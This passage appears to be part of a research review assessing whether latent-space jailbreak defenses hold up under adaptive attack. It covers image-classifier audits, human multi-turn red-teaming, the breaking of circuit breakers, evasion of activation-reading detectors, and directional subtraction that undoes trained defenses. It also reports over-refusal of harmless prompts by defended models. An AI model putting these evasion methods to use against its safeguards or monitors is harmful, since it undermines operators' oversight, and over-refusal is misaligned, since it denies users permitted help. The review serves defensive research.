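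Fu and Wang tested one practical implication by adding a penalty for unequal singular values to continuous adversarial training. In Llama 2 7B, the penalty reduced PAIR's success rate from 13.4% to 4.6% and changed the quality of ordinary answers little. In Vicuna 7B, answer quality rose from 36.7 to 65.1 on a 100-point scale, but PAIR's success rate doubled to 16.0%. In a Llama 3 model, answer quality fell from 45.7 to 29.7.

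These results weakly support the theory. The version with the penalty also put one-fifth as much weight on the adversarial part of training, which could explain some of the differences. Making the penalty stronger or weaker had no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to how their training algorithm rescales gradients.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the theory from regression to classification, where each class is a Gaussian cluster of points. Classification is closer than regression to a choice between refusing and complying, but the models are still linear transformers.

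### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter a model's decision on a given input. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that adversarial training doesn't provide one, because its search may miss the worst perturbation.

One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how much the network can amplify a change. If the scores change by at most L times the size of the change in the input, the decision is safe against every change smaller than

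(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L)

with sizes measured as ordinary distances. For a score difference of 3, the safe distance is 2.1 if L = 1 and only 0.002 if L = 1,000. Multiplying the limits for individual layers gives a simple estimate of L, but 32 layers that could each double a change give a factor of over 4 billion. Standard attention layers are a further obstacle, because they have no such limit that holds for all inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified networks with a billion parameters, but their architecture is designed for this purpose and the guarantees cover only small changes to the input.

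A certificate also guarantees only that a decision is stable, so a model that is wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified region, as Brau and colleagues note. If a chat model has already accepted a jailbreak, the certificate would guarantee that it keeps complying throughout that region.

Existing certificates for language models mostly cover edits to the prompt. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that success rates decline gradually and replaces the assumption with a probabilistic one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also certifies robustness to a limited amount of change in the prompt. According to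 *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), the earlier certificates apply only to single prompts, not conversations.

Some defenses in activation space come with theorems, but the theorems depend on a function learned from data. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a function b on safe and unsafe activations h, and treats h as safe when b(h) ≥ 0. When an activation falls outside this safe region, the method calculates the smallest correction that steers it back. The guarantee holds only if b captures what is actually harmful, so a jailbreak can get past the defense if b classifies its harmful activations as safe. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) has the same limitation because it uses a trained classifier to estimate which activations will lead to harmful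 answers.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that the desired behavior increases in proportion to a steering vector's length, while helpfulness falls with the square of that length. Doubling the length therefore doubles the gain in the desired behavior but quadruples the loss of helpfulness. Small corrections can be worthwhile, but a vector long enough to guarantee the behavior makes the model less useful.

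No one appears to have proved a worst-case guarantee for latent adversarial training, or any other latent-space defense, in a realistic chat model. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies properties of parts of a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, but explicitly disclaims any guarantee for all possible inputs.

A proof that a model refuses under every activation change smaller than ε would rule out jailbreaks only if someone also proved that no wording of a harmful request can shift the activations by ε or more. Such a limit is conceivable for a short suffix, but an attacker who can rewrite the whole request or spread it over a long conversation has far more ways to exceed it.

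## How image-classifier defenses fared under adaptive attack

Researchers have been breaking one another's image-classifier defenses for about a decade, so their field has the longest record of which defenses last. The attackers studied each defense and redesigned their attacks around it, so the record bears on step 4 of the durability argument, though only by analogy. In most of these tests, the attackers could see the whole network and looked for a change to the image that people would hardly notice.

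### Three audits

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images. Most looked for a property that altered images seemed to share, and several looked for it in the classifier's hidden layers. One method, which used a second network to read the hidden layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to avoid detection, it caught 81% while flagging 28% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector, and this defeated the detector completely. The attack had to change the images about 34% more than before, but they still looked the same as the originals.

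Another detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in ordinary digits and which attacks typically raised a little. Attacks didn't need to change these pixels to work, and the difference disappeared on the color photographs of CIFAR-10.

Jailbreaks could also share a trace that they don't need in order to work, which is a reason for caution about step 1. The evidence is stronger for the refusal direction than for the border pixels, though, because when Yu and colleagues restored the refusal component, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

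In the next audit, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers argued, without offering proofs, that these defenses would withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine depended on making the network's gradients useless to an attacker. The audit broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

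Researchers responded by testing their defenses more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 newer defenses based on a wide range of ideas, almost all of which their developers had tested with adaptive attacks. They broke all 13, at least in part, and reduced most of them to the level of a baseline model. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. In many of those papers, the researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own.

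| Audit | Defenses examined | Defenses that fell | Original tests that were adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | About a third |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13, at least partly | Nearly all |

Only two of these 32 defenses held up, and both train the network on adversarial images. One had been presented as only slightly robust, and it kept about 16% accuracy when pixels were changed by roughly 4 levels, compared with over 70% for the other.

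### Defenses that blocked the search

Many of these defenses failed because they stopped a particular search method from finding the weakness but left the weakness in place.

A defense might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. Values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 0.7, so a tiny change has no effect, and the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. But 0.64 becomes 0.6, and the network may be as sensitive to the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 as it was without the defense. Athalye and colleagues got around defenses like this by using a smooth approximation of the step that blocks the gradient when computing the gradient, while still running the real defense to get the network's output.

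Other defenses added randomness, which makes the gradient from any single run unreliable. Attackers got around this by averaging gradients over many runs. One such defense switched off hidden units at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Its accuracy fell to zero when Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of a longer attack.

Gradients can also vanish by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found a published network with this problem. It kept 79.7% accuracy under an attack that used the standard loss, but only 41.2% under one that the scale of the scores didn't affect.

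Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defense is blocking the attacker's gradient search, such as when attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do, or when random guessing finds failures that a gradient search misses. One such sign had already appeared in the original paper on a defense they audited. The designers' direct attack left the network with 80% accuracy, while attack images they had made for a different network cut it to 67%.

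The language-model results may show the same problem. In Coalson and Hong's experiments, random changes to the prompt beat targeted LAT far more often than the standard jailbreak attacks did on average. The comparison isn't fair, because the random attack had thousands of attempts per request, but it suggests that the standard attacks missed weaknesses.

### Why adversarial training lasted

The main defense to survive adaptive attack was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in small steps that raise the loss, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the size limit. They ran PGD against the current version of the network throughout training, so each new attack targeted the weaknesses the network still had.

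Madry and colleagues used adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 levels. Athalye and colleagues later measured 47% under attack. Croce and Hein got 44.0% with a stronger combination of attacks, a small decline after other researchers had spent years trying to break the defense.

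The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with an attack that took only one large step, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images the attack produced but had no resistance to PGD. Thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, had a similar problem. Its designers trained against an attack adapted to the encoding and reported 80% accuracy, but a better attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found that many later defenses combining adversarial training with another idea were also less robust than adversarial training alone.

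Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that PGD was a strong enough attack to train against. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss. But training against a strong attack requires a large enough network. Their smallest networks learned to assign every image to the same class, much as a chat model might learn to refuse everything.

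### Perturbations outside the training set

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on changes up to a fixed size, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they allowed changes only slightly larger.

How the size of a change is measured also matters. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual limit, ℓ∞, lets an attacker change each number by up to 8 levels. Another common limit, ℓ2, restricts the overall length of the change, usually to 127.5 levels. Under ℓ2, an attacker can change one number by about 127 levels if they change nothing else, which is 16 times as much as ℓ∞ allows. Changing every number by 8 levels, as ℓ∞ allows, produces a change with a length of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 levels, which is 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so training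 on one doesn't cover all the changes allowed under the other.

Some protection carries over to kinds of changes not used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit network, trained on ℓ∞ changes, also resisted fairly large ℓ2 changes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein slightly modified the architecture and training of ImageNet networks. This improved robustness to the ℓ∞ changes used in training, and even more so to ℓ2 changes and ℓ1 changes, where the limit is on the sum of all the individual changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports large gains under all three limits from training on a web-scale collection of images.

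Networks are still much less robust to kinds of changes they weren't trained on, though. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten networks, apparently the accuracy they lose when the attacker can choose among several ways of measuring a change's size. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews the same history, concludes that adversarial training still holds up but doesn't transfer from one kind of attack to another. The universal patches described earlier are a more extreme case.

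### Progress on the main benchmark

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It scores them with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks and which needs no tuning. When they ran it on 49 published networks, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

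The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard from each year or earlier, under changes of up to 8 levels.

| Up to | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Accuracy under attack rose by almost 22 points in the first two years and by less than 8 in the next four. The 2024 network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The network classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% under attack, so barely visible changes still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

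Much of the later progress came from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained the leading network on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself has only 60,000. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they estimate that matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern chips. They put human accuracy on attacked images at around 90%, because about a tenth of those images no longer fit their original labels.

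*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading network on ImageNet, where the limit is 4 levels, has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack. The leaderboard may be missing better networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes one that beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. A 2023 network by Singh and colleagues scored 53.6% in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). If the old record was at least that high, the newer network would reach about 65%.

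Making a classifier robust still lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The equivalent drawback for a chat model is over-refusal.

### Defenses in hidden layers

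The ImageNet leader is an adversarially trained network with an add-on called *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). Wherever a hidden value is close to its average over the training data, MeanSparse replaces it with that average to stop attackers from exploiting small variations. On three networks for which RobustBench lists an adaptive attack, the add-on seemed to help until someone tested it with an attack designed for it.

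| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 leader | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

In all three, the gain turned into a small loss. The adaptive attack used the same kind of gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues had published six years earlier. The 62.1% for ImageNet comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may also be slightly too high. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes another hidden-layer add-on, which raised a small network's accuracy under standard attacks by 5 points. MeanSparse also did well under standard attacks, so it would be worth waiting for an attack designed for the new method before judging it.

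Latent adversarial training has a more direct ancestor. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, took networks that already had adversarial training and attacked their hidden layers directly. The hidden layers were much easier to attack than the input. The group therefore trained the networks for a few more passes through the data, combining two losses:

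loss = ω × (loss on the altered image) + (1 − ω) × (loss on the altered hidden layer)

They used PGD to find both alterations. For the hidden layer, they set the size limit, ε, based on how far real adversarial images shifted that layer. This is a sensible method, and developers of language models could similarly base ε on known jailbreaks, although the limit might be too small for new ones.

On CIFAR-10, this LAT raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 46.2% to 53.0% and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Adding random noise to the same layer barely helped, so the benefit depended on searching for harmful changes. Accuracy under attack also rose from 22.2% to 26.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 53.5% to 60.0% on a dataset of house-number images.

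Croce and Hein retested this network and several others that defended or trained on hidden layers. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, using the lowest figure later listed on RobustBench.

| Defense | Originally reported | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on images only | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| LAT added to adversarial training | 53.0% | 49.1% |
| Training on changes that scatter hidden features | 60.6% | 36.6% |
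| Keeping only the largest activations in each layer | 52.4% | 7.4% |
| Keeping the classes apart in hidden layers | 32.3% | 0.3% |

LAT is the only hidden-layer method in the table that stayed ahead of ordinary adversarial training, with a lead of about 5 points. There was also little sign that it was blocking the attack's search. Its accuracy fell from 51.8% under an attack with the standard loss to 49.2% under one that ignored the scale of the scores, while feature scattering's fell from 64.4% to 37.3%.

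This is the most encouraging precedent for LAT in language models, but it has some weaknesses. Kumari and colleagues reported results for whichever layer worked best, which may have slightly inflated them. AutoAttack doesn't target the hidden layers, and RobustBench lists no attack designed specifically for this defense. The method was also added to adversarial training on images, which provided most of the robustness. The main language-model versions have no equivalent, because they perturb activations without also training on attacked prompts.

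### Lessons for language models

Supporters of LAT can point out that it shares the feature that made adversarial training last. At each step, targeted LAT searches for a new perturbation against the current model, and the model has to change in response. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke did not fix the classifier's weakness.

This precedent gives less support to ReFAT and DeepRefusal, because they remove a direction computed from averages instead of searching for the worst perturbation. This makes them closer to the one-step training that failed for Mądry and colleagues. ReFAT does recompute its direction as the model changes, but there is only weak evidence that removing that direction comes close to the worst perturbation.

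Critics can reply that even the best image defense protected networks mainly against the changes they had trained on. If LAT behaves the same way, it will protect a model against prompts that shift its activations much as the training did, but much less against other prompts. We have already seen something like this with CodeChameleon and the prompts Hu and colleagues generated.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as success. Athalye and colleagues write that a defense is no more robust if it only makes each attack take ten times as long, whereas Step 4 requires only that attacks not be quick and easy. If a company runs its own model, outsiders also can't compute its gradients, a protection that these audits deliberately removed. In one test by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself and 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained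 copy. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked one detector through a copy trained on different data, 98% of their altered images fooled the original.

Results from image classifiers could mislead us about language models. Image researchers had agreed on a limit to how much an attacker could change an image, so they could say that adversarial training survived attacks within that limit. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so a language-model defense can withstand every attack in a paper without anyone knowing what share of the possible attacks it has faced.

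Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack take 100 steps per run, and on adversarially trained classifiers they usually come close to the best known result. GCG needs far more computation to optimize a single suffix, and may still miss a simple rewording that works. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a chat model than for an image classifier.

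People are much better at attacking chat models than at attacking image classifiers. Hardly anyone could work out by hand which pixels to change by 8 levels, but many people can think of another way to ask for something. They can also read a refusal, guess what caused it and try a different approach, which the attacks in these audits could not do.

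## Adaptive attacks on latent-space defenses in language models

Step 4 of the durability argument is that attackers can't, with little effort, suppress whatever a model relies on after training. Testing this requires attacks chosen or designed for the trained model. Researchers have run such attacks on circuit breakers, the targeted LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues, and a few other defenses that act on activations, but apparently not on the newer forms of LAT.

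### An audit of 12 defenses

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards them for prompts that work), automated searches that keep varying the most promising prompts, and human attackers.

For each defense, the researchers picked whichever of the four attacks they thought most likely to succeed, because one working attack is enough to show that a defense isn't robust. Since the choice of attack and the test set varied across defenses, the results can't be used to rank them. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the automated judge.

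| How the defense works | Number tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Runs a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case tested for the other |

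Ten of the 12 defenses are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model processes, such as an email. The other two are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and only one of them, circuit breakers, acts on the model's activations. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning beat circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests.

None of the 12 defenses used LAT, so the audit's results apply to it only by analogy. Nasr et al. compare their results with early work on image classifiers, where training on precomputed or weak perturbations failed against adaptive attacks. They make an exception for methods that optimize new perturbations during training, which have made image classifiers meaningfully robust to the kind of attack they were trained on.

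Targeted LAT also optimizes its perturbations during training, but it perturbs activations rather than prompts, so it only partly fits the exception. The comparison is a good reason to test LAT separately, though we can't predict the result from it.

### Conversations with people

Li, Han and colleagues had already run one such test in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). They hired experienced red-teamers (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) to hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, including the LAT model of Sheshadri and colleagues. The red-teamers had only a chat window and a choice of three randomness settings, so they couldn't see the model's internal states or write the start of its replies.

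Up to three people independently attempted to jailbreak each of 240 HarmBench requests, with at most 30 minutes per person. A jailbreak counted only if the person who produced it, a second person and then GPT-4o all approved it. GPT-4o rejected about 11% of the LAT jailbreaks that people had approved. The table compares the results with those of six automated attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

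| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human conversations | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| DERTA, which trains models to break off harmful answers | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet, a commercial model with circuit breakers | Not tested | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The LAT model looked about as robust as the circuit-breaker model under automated attacks, but human attackers broke it far more often. Cygnet's developers had reported a success rate of zero for every prompt-based attack they tried.

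The times exclude failed attempts. People failed to break 59 requests on the LAT model. If each of those took one full half-hour, the average is about 27 minutes of skilled work per success, and more if several people tried. For this model, that is strong evidence against step 4 on almost any reading of "cheaply".

The experiment doesn't show which feature of the human attacks mattered. Unlike the algorithms, people used judgment, had many turns and could change the randomness setting. Over 91% of the successful HarmBench attacks across the four defenses took more than one turn, which suggests that conversation helped, but nobody tried limiting the red-teamers to a single message. Li and colleagues caution that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

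The red-teamers didn't attack an undefended Llama 3, so we can't tell how much LAT slowed them down. Successful attacks took longest on the LAT model, and one red-teamer described it as stronger than most models they had worked with. Others noticed that once it began refusing, it was hard to draw back into conversation, even with harmless questions. This may have protected it against clumsy attackers while frustrating ordinary users.

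The result is from 2024 and concerns one early LAT model, but later work hasn't replaced it. Researchers have retested targeted LAT many times, but with automated attacks. Hu and colleagues' generated prompts nearly always beat it in a single turn, so it is vulnerable to single prompts as well as long conversations. The main tests of the newer forms of LAT also used single prompts.

### Circuit breakers after 2024

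Circuit breakers have had more scrutiny. Their original evaluation, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2024), was already stricter than most because it included attacks on the model's internal representations and on its input embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens of a prompt.

Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield* that, within weeks, two other researchers made three changes to the embedding attack and reached a 100% success rate on both released circuit-breaker models. The first evaluation had used the right kind of attack but hadn't tuned it well enough.

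An attack on embeddings requires access to the model, so on its own it was little evidence that the defense would fail against people who can only send prompts. The human conversations provided some of that evidence by breaking the circuit-breaker model on about half of the requests, and the 2025 audit provided the rest, because its attacker model produced ordinary text. By then the defense had failed both against people with access to the model and against people who could only send text. Its designers had also tested it in models that process images or call software functions, but these attacks didn't cover those uses.

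Whether this failure counts against LAT depends partly on how we classify circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues group them with defenses trained on existing attacks, an approach that had already failed for images. Li and colleagues call both circuit breakers and LAT "attack-agnostic" because neither is optimized against a particular attack. If we accept that classification, the failure is a worse sign for LAT, since avoiding dependence on known attacks evidently wasn't enough. However, the two methods train models to respond differently to a disturbed internal state, so one could fail where the other works.

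The circuit-breaker model was also less usable than its first tests suggested. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from Confirm Labs, found that refusals of OR-Bench's harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%. On a sample of everyday conversations, Confirm Labs got results close to those of the model's developers. It considers OR-Bench the more informative test because a model can resist more attacks simply by becoming more likely to refuse prompts that contain certain words.

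### Whether a higher attack cost counts

The same post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, reported a weakness in circuit breakers that was found on the fourth try, using a single example. One commenter objected that this reveals little about how much harder the defense makes an attacker's job. The commenter would consider it a very strong result for the defense if an attacker needed four times as many GCG runs per success and still succeeded inconsistently. Another replied that a robustness method has to be judged by its worst case, so one example can be enough.

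Nasr and colleagues favor worst-case testing. They give their attackers ample computing power and say they aim to find out whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Designers in computer security normally assume a capable opponent in this way. The standard is severe for a chat model, though, and a defense that fails it may still stop most people who try to get past it.

How much it matters that a defense demands more effort from attackers depends on how much effort each attempt takes. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the effect of repeated attempts. Their defense rewrites the prompt and checks the answer but leaves activations alone, and they say it is meant to make attacks take more effort rather than prevent them. With the defense on Qwen2.5 7B, a fixed set of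 attack prompts had a success rate of 9.7%, while an attacker model with ten attempts per request succeeded on 45.0% of requests.

If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, the rate after n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The actual rate was lower, probably because some requests fail on almost every attempt while others succeed within a few. Much of the rise in success rate remained even when the attacker couldn't read the model's replies, so it came mostly from repeated attempts. A small program can automate these attempts, so needing four times as many is a minor obstacle.

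The increase matters more when people carry out the attacks. Li and colleagues gave red-teamers a total of 240 hours to recover specialist biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The red-teamers succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defenses, and the researchers suspect that attackers would need relevant expertise. A defense that only people with rare skills can beat may still be worth having.

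Defenders should therefore report how much effort an attack takes with and without the defense, in units that matter to attackers, such as hours of skilled work or money. Studies of latent-space defenses rarely do this. For LAT, we know roughly how much effort a successful human attack took, but not how much it would have taken without LAT.

### A detector that reads activations

Derya and Sunar do compare the resources required, for a defense called JBShield. JBShield leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks its activations for two signals, one of harmful content and one of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both are strong, and a second component can then adjust the activations to make a refusal more likely. Its developers had reported that attacks they had adapted to the detector had a success rate of zero.

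Derya and Sunar tested JBShield on Llama 3 8B with suffix attacks and 100 HarmBench requests, assuming that the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the detector. When an attack targeted only the refusal direction, at most 6.1% of its suffixes produced an undetected harmful answer. Suppressing refusal evidently left other traces that JBShield could detect.

They then designed an attack that also took the detector into account. It found suffixes for 88 of the 100 requests, and 47 of these suffixes (53.4%) evaded the detector and obtained a harmful answer. With the second component switched on, the number fell to 27 (30.7%). Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples changed these rates but didn't stop the attack.

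JBShield failed because it raised an alarm only when it detected both signals, so an attacker could evade it by weakening either one. It also read each signal at a single layer. If a model has several ways to refuse, an attacker would, at least in principle, have to defeat all of them, because any one is enough to stop a harmful answer.

Derya and Sunar's replacement detector measures how strongly the activations point along the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It compares these with the usual values for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones:

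d(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

Here f(x) is the list of 15 numbers, μ is their average for one kind of prompt, and Σ records how much they vary and how they vary together. The detector flags a prompt if the smaller of the two distances is too large. It doesn't flag a plain harmful request, because the model can be expected to refuse it.

This distance can reveal unusual combinations of measurements even when each measurement looks normal on its own. Suppose two measurements usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If a prompt is one standard deviation above average on both, its distance is about 1.0, but if it is one standard deviation above on one and one below on the other, its distance is about 4.5.

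The new detector caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had made against JBShield, at a setting meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. They then attacked the new detector with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 515 search steps on average, compared with 40.

This is a real improvement over JBShield, but both figures could overstate the new detector's robustness. The search stopped after 600 steps, and most attempts ran close to that limit, so an attacker who searched longer might do better. The same people also designed both the detector and the attacks on it.

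Derya and Sunar's explanation for the defense's success is doubtful too. They argue that an attacker faces a conflict, because weakening refusal moves the activations away from the pattern of a harmless prompt. They define the refusal direction as the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, so harmful prompts should score higher along it. They report the reverse, which suggests a sign error. With the sign corrected, weakening refusal should generally bring a harmful prompt closer to the harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues saw with their suffix. The defense may instead be hard to beat because an attacker has to match 15 measurements at once.

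An attacker could also succeed without adapting to the new detector. It caught only 58% of prompts made by PAIR, the rewriting attack, and 72% of those made by AutoDAN, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%. PAIR's fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless requests. Researchers have repeatedly evaded monitors that read activations, including monitors based on the same distance measure. Derya and Sunar's results come from one model, so the 13-fold increase in effort and the 7% rate may not hold for others.

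### Activation training against a trained attacker

The best recent result for a defense of this general kind comes from Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Their method starts from pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it, and trains the model so that the second produces the same activations as the first:

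loss = sum over layers l and closing tokens t of ‖ h_new(jailbreak)[l, t] − h_old(plain request)[l, t] ‖²

The closing tokens are the few formatting tokens just before the model starts to reason. The original model, h_old, usually refuses the plain request, so matching its activations should restore the refusal. Yu and colleagues restored the refusal component by hand while the model ran, whereas this method trains the model to restore the whole activation itself. Unlike LAT, which searches for changes that might be harmful, it corrects changes that real jailbreaks cause.

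The researchers trained each of five reasoning models on about 100 such pairs. They used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model against each defended version, and gave the attacker up to 40 attempts per request. For comparison, they tested models trained on the same pairs to imitate safe reasoning and answers, without any constraint on activations.

| Model | No defense | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
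|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |

These results show that an attacker trained against the finished model doesn't always succeed, and that a static evaluation can reveal much less than an adaptive one. Fixed jailbreak prompts had success rates of only 2.4% and 11.2% against the activation-trained versions of Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 4, respectively.

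When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with text arguing for compliance, the activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-trained models complied. Written reasoning can undo a refusal in reasoning models, so it seems to help if the refusal is determined before the reasoning begins.

Some evidence suggests that a stronger attacker would do better, however. The trained attacker succeeded on 36% of requests against the output-trained Qwen3 1.7B, but fixed prompts had succeeded on 51%. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, so this attacker was missing prompts that work. It also started from examples of PAIR jailbreaks, the type the defense had trained on, which may have kept it from trying very different approaches. The researchers didn't test gradient attacks.

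The protection was much weaker against prompt injection, where a trained attacker still succeeded in 37% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Activation training against jailbreaks also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 percentage points.

The trained defense still seems to depend on one direction. Shah's group averaged the difference between the activations of the trained and original models. Subtracting a large enough multiple of this average from the trained Qwen3 8B's activations made it comply with most jailbreaks, although the attacker model had never broken it with a prompt. So a model may withstand a fairly capable prompt attacker without having several independent ways to refuse, as long as prompts can't easily shift its activations along the direction it relies on. Anyone with the weights can still undo the defense by subtracting that direction.

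This result is hard to compare with the successful attack on circuit breakers. Both involved attackers trained by reinforcement learning, but different teams built the attackers, with different budgets and target models. Someone would have to run the same attacker against both defenses to find out whether activation training is more robust or was only tested against a weaker attacker.

### The newer forms of LAT

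No one appears to have published an independent adaptive test of ReFAT or target-free LAT. This limits what we can conclude about durability, because ReFAT is the method most directly built on the idea of a shared refusal direction, and target-free LAT has some of the best benchmark results. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues did not redesign any of their seven attacks to exploit how target-free LAT works.

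It is unclear whether anyone outside Coalson and Hong's team has attacked fail-closed training. The team's tests didn't include a prompt designed to suppress all of a trained model's refusal directions.

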